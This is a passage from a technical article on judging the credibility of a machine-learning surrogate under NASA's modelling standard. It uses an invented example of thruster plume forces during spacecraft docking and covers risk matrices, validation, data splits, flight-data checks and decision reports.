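| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
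| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in red boxes are clear candidates for meeting every requirement of the standard. For models in yellow boxes, the project and the technical authority decide together whether to apply it. There is no strong reason to apply it to models in green boxes. Projects may adjust the matrix or use another method, but they must record which one they used.

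In the invented docking example, a broken hinge on the solar array would count as major damage to flight hardware, which is a significant consequence. If the surrogate is the only source of information about the force, its influence is controlling and the box is red. Credible results from a second model would lower the influence by one level, but the box would still be red. The solver that produced the training data is a doubtful choice for that second model, since the surrogate inherits its errors. A yellow box would require ample flight or test data from similar systems, plus either some data from the real system or credible results from another model.

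The same surrogate might fall in a green box during an early design study, where a wrong prediction would delay the schedule only slightly and most of the evidence comes from tests. Approval for one use therefore doesn't carry over to another.

### Scores without a pass mark

NASA requires two assessments of a model's credibility. The first covers how engineers built and tested the model, and has five factors, including verification, validation and the origin of the data. The second covers a particular use of the model, and has six factors, including the quality of the inputs and the treatment of uncertainty. NASA suggests scoring each factor from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. It advises against combining the scores, so a good review process can't make up for missing measurements.

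Three of the factors are demanding for a plume surrogate:

- **Validation.** Engineers may validate a surrogate against a more detailed model, but the surrogate can then score no higher than that model does. A plume solver checked only against the Shuttle experiment, with different thrusters and a different spacecraft, would probably score 2, which is the level for a comparison with a representative system. Its surrogate could then score at most 2, however closely it matched the solver.
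- **Uncertainty.** A score of 3 requires numerical estimates that include every known source of uncertainty. The surrogate's 0.05 N doesn't qualify, because the team knows about the solver's errors and the uncertain inputs.
- **Use.** A model's first use scores at most 1, even within the range where engineers have validated it. Higher scores require earlier uses similar to the proposed one.

The standard sets no minimum score, so the project chooses its own thresholds, and engineers must report any gap between the threshold and the score. They must also report the uncertainty of the result and how they estimated it. The estimate may be numerical or verbal, and a clear statement that none is available also satisfies the requirement. A supplier could therefore comply without providing a usable standard deviation. The approving engineer has to set acceptance criteria that rule this out, and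 the standard requires the project to record such criteria.

### What the documents cover on learned models

The standard has no section on AI, but it mentions surrogates when it explains that the reference for validation can be a more detailed model. According to NASA's handbook, a surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the model it imitates, plus its own, and a machine-learning surrogate used for a critical decision needs the same evaluation of credibility and risk as any other model.

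The handbook also lists evidence specific to AI. Engineers should show where the training data came from, test the model on independent data, and include off-nominal conditions as well as normal ones. They should check whether the network has learned coincidental patterns and whether its training data are "too clean" to prepare it for noisy inputs. This last problem is likely for a plume surrogate, because every solver run has an exact distance and angle, while a spacecraft's sensors measure them only approximately.

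NASA suggests showing that there are enough training data to fit every model parameter with the necessary confidence, which is hard to apply literally to neural networks. They often have more parameters than training cases, and some still predict new cases well, so independent tests are better evidence than a parameter count. The handbook also warns that evaluation may be difficult or impossible if the supplier keeps the training data private. Suppliers of "open" models often publish the parameters but not the data.

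A surrogate on board a spacecraft is also flight software, which falls under separate NASA requirements for software engineering. These requirements cover how engineers write, test and control the program, but not the credibility of its predictions.

Other organisations have addressed machine learning directly. ECSS, the European space standards body, published a machine learning handbook in 2024. Like NASA's handbook, it gives guidance rather than requirements, which ECSS sets in its standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper the same year on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It includes objectives for defining a model's operating conditions and for keeping test data independent of training data. The paper is guidance for aviation, and EASA doesn't certify spacecraft. ASME, whose V&V 20 standard covers comparing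 flow solvers with measurements, has a separate group for machine learning, VVUQ 70. A docking team can borrow methods from all of these, but it has to make its own case that they suit a plume in a vacuum.

### A stated range of use

The first piece of evidence is a description of the cases for which the team wants approval. For a plume surrogate, the description should list the client's shape and array positions, the distances and angles, the thrusters and their operating states, and the quantity the surrogate predicts.

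NASA distinguishes the limits within which a model produces results from the domain of validation, the region in which those results agree well enough with a reference. The team needs to state two such regions for a surrogate, because its results can be compared with either the solver or measurements. Suppose the solver runs cover distances from 2 to 20 metres and the ground tests cover 5 to 8 metres. A firing at 4 metres is within the range of the solver runs but outside the range of the tests. A supplier who uses the solver as the reference could correctly describe the firing as within the domain of validation, so the approving engineer should always find out which reference the claim relies on.

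The two difficult crash runs showed that a range for each input isn't enough, so the description should also include the list of solver runs.

### Four separate sets of data

The team needs separate solver runs for training the surrogate, calibrating its uncertainty estimates, testing it on familiar cases, and testing it on cases that differ from the training data. A hypothetical plan with 500 runs might use 300 for training, 100 for calibration, 60 for familiar cases and 40 for the differing ones. At 48 hours each, the runs would take 1,000 days on one processor, or 50 days on twenty.

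The team should split the data into training and test sets by whole approach or whole spacecraft. If it assigns moments from the same approach at random, a test case may be almost identical to a training case a second earlier, and the surrogate will look more accurate than it is. For the shifted tests, the team should leave something out of the training data that could plausibly change in service, such as one type of solar array or a band of approach angles. The team can learn how the surrogate behaves with a new array from forty runs with an array type missing from the training data, but it will learn little about how the surrogate behaves with a new thruster.

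If the team changes the network because of poor results on the 60 familiar tests, those same runs can no longer test it independently, because their results influenced the changes. A fair second test needs new runs, so the team should plan to keep some in reserve.

### Tests of the decision and comparison with measurements

The tests should measure errors in the total force on the array, since the decision depends on that quantity, and should use the exact rule that the spacecraft will apply. The approving engineer needs to know how often the rule would approve a firing when the solver's force exceeds 0.40 N, and how often it would forbid a harmless one. When failures are rare, the number of test cases limits how low a failure rate the team can demonstrate.

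The team must set the acceptance criteria before it sees the results, and the criteria should limit the width of the intervals as well as the number of misses. NASA's minimum condition for a favourable comparison is that the uncertainty intervals of the model and the measurement overlap. On its own, this condition is easier to meet with a model that has wider intervals. The Hall thruster model of Marks and colleagues met it in orbit with an overlap of 0.2 millinewtons, although the model's median was 8 percent below the measured thrust. A team could also require the two central values to differ by less than a tenth of the limit, which is 0.04 N in the docking example.

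The approving engineer should also see each measurement beside the solver's result and the surrogate's prediction for the same conditions, so that errors in the solver and the surrogate can't cancel unnoticed. Engineers must exclude from validation any measurement they used to adjust the solver.

### A frozen version and a rule for unfamiliar cases

All of this evidence applies only to one version of the surrogate. NASA describes release as the point when engineers establish a controlled version of a model and its documents. After that, they must evaluate, justify and authorise any change before releasing a revision.

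The controlled version of a surrogate has to include more than the network's parameters, because a new scale factor, a different number of dropout passes or a library update that leaves dropout switched off would also change the reported uncertainty. The team should store a set of inputs with their expected predictions and standard deviations, and check that the surrogate reproduces them on the flight computer after installation. If the surrogate learns from new data in flight, each update creates a new version to which the old test results no longer apply.

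The real system can also change. The standard requires guidance on when a model becomes obsolete. A plume surrogate might become obsolete after a thruster replacement or a certain number of firings, or when a client's array has moved.

The last item is a rule that lets engineers use a model outside its permissible uses or tested domains if they attach a warning, which the standard calls a placard. The placard must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the result. In the Columbia analysis, the engineers warned in their slides that the impact was well outside the test data. To write a placard, they would also have had to assess what that meant for the predicted damage.

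In flight, the response has to be automatic. In the docking example, that response is the hold manoeuvre. The team should test the rule by giving the software an unknown array, a missing standard deviation and a distance outside the range, and confirming that the spacecraft holds each time.

### Checking predictions in flight

Once the spacecraft has fired near a client, the team can compare the predicted force with one inferred from telemetry, the data that the two spacecraft send to the ground. If a firing lasts Δt and changes the client's rotation rate by Δω, the average force is

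F = IΔω / (aΔt)

where I is the client's moment of inertia and a is the lever arm. For the example satellite, with a moment of inertia of 1,000 kg·m² and an arm of four metres, a change of 0.08 degrees per second during a one-second firing implies a force of 0.35 N. The calculation assumes that the plume pushes only on the array and that the client's own control system is not turning it at the same time. A strain gauge on the hinge would give a more direct measurement.

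If the moment of inertia and the arm are each uncertain by 5 percent, the inferred force has its own error of about 0.02 N. Adding this in quadrature to the 0.084 N from the full error budget gives 0.086 N. The inferred force differs from the surrogate's prediction of 0.25 N by 0.10 N, so the standardised error is 0.10/0.086, or about 1.2, which is unremarkable.

Over n firings, the team adds up the squared standardised errors:

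Q = Σ (Fᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here Fᵢ is the inferred force, μᵢ the prediction and σᵢ the total standard deviation for firing i. If the errors are independent and normal with a mean of zero, and the standard deviations are correct, Q follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For 20 firings, Q has a mean of 20 and falls between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95 percent of cases, which corresponds to a z-RMS between 0.69 and 1.31.

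The team needs to divide by the total standard deviation. If it used the surrogate's 0.05 N alone, Q would average about 59 even with a correct error budget, and the team would blame the surrogate for errors it was never meant to cover.

Twenty firings are enough to detect a large error in the standard deviations but not a modest one. If the real errors are twice as large as the standard deviations imply, Q exceeds 34.2 about 99 percent of the time, but if they are only 30 percent larger, it does so 44 percent of the time. A result inside the range is therefore weak evidence that the standard deviations are exactly right.

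The assumption of independence will probably fail, because the solver's error makes up about half of the variance in the docking budget and firings at the same client from similar positions would largely share it. If half of the variance is common to all 20 firings, Q falls outside the range about 30 percent of the time even when every standard deviation is correct. The team can avoid this by checking the average error and the scatter around it separately. If telemetry error is ignored, the part of the budget that varies between firings has a standard deviation of 0.058 N. The average error of 20 firings should lie within about 0.12 N of zero, and the sum of squared deviations from that average, divided by 0.058², should be between 8.9 and 32.9.

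The average error can also reduce the uncertainty. If the telemetry error of 0.02 N is the same in every firing, 20 firings measure the shared error to within about 0.024 N, which can replace the 0.06 N in the budget. If the average error is zero, the total standard deviation for the next similar firing falls from 0.084 N to 0.063 N, and the chance of exceeding the limit at a prediction of 0.25 N falls from 3.7 to 0.9 percent, below the operator's 1 percent ceiling. The team would have to collect the data in firings that were already acceptable, such as gentler ones from farther away, and show that the shared error is the same at closer range.

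### Responding to a breach

If Q or either of the separate checks is too high, the software should stop using the surrogate to approve firings and fall back on manoeuvres that the team has approved by other means. The team can then run the solver for the same firings, using the measured distances and angles. If the solver matches the telemetry, the error is in the surrogate, which needs retraining or recalibration and then a new approval. If the solver matches the surrogate but not the telemetry, the error is in the solver, the inputs or the measurement, and retraining on more runs of the same solver won't correct it.

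A value that is too low suggests that the intervals are too wide or that the firings aren't independent. The team doesn't need to stop immediately, but it should find the reason before narrowing any margin.

The team should also set an error limit for a single firing, so that it can respond to one very large error without waiting for the twentieth firing. It has to decide in advance how often to calculate Q, because repeating a 5 percent test after every firing will eventually produce a false alarm. NASA requires engineers to track each defect until they resolve it, and to warn decision-makers about any still open.

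### What the decision-maker should see

NASA requires a report to decision-makers to include the uncertainty, explicit warnings, the credibility assessments, the findings of any technical reviews, the qualifications of the people involved and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. That can run to many pages. For the planned firing in the docking example, the first page could contain the following invented entries:

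| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction and limit | 0.25 N against a limit of 0.40 N |
| 95 percent interval for the real force | 0.09 N to 0.41 N |
| Chance of exceeding the limit | 3.7 percent, with a ceiling of 1 percent |
| Errors included | Surrogate 0.05 N, solver 0.06 N, inputs and variation between firings 0.03 N |
| Errors excluded | Damage to the array since launch, errors that don't follow a normal distribution |
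| Nearest training cases | Solver gave 0.28 N at 3.8 metres and 0.22 N at 4.3 metres, same angle and thruster |
| Warning | Ground tests covered 5 to 8 metres, and this firing is at 4 metres |
| Results that would change the decision | A solver force of 0.244 N or less, or a new firing with a predicted force below about 0.205 N |
| Recommendation | Hold, or brake from just over 4.5 metres |

The nearest training cases let an engineer check the prediction without understanding the network. Here the two solver forces lie on either side of 0.25 N and fall with distance, as they should. If the nearest run were at 9 metres, or had a different array, the engineer would know the prediction was mostly extrapolation. The software should choose these cases by physical inputs such as distance and angle, because feature collapse in the network could make an unrelated case look like a close match. The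 page should also show the surrogate's errors on the nearest test cases.

Whether more work is worthwhile depends on which results would change the decision. On that basis, braking slightly earlier seems better here than waiting for a solver run.

In real-time control, nobody reads such a page before each firing, so the engineer who approves the table of permitted forces should see one for each group of similar firings, including the cases closest to the limit.

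The standard also recommends, but does not require, that the report include dissenting technical opinions. A dissent is most useful when it is quantified. Suppose one engineer thinks ground tests at 5 metres or more justify a solver error of 0.08 N at close range instead of 0.06 N. The total standard deviation would be 0.099 N, and the risk of braking from 4.5 metres would rise from 0.8 to 2.0 percent. The decision-maker would have to settle that disagreement before accepting the recommended alternative.
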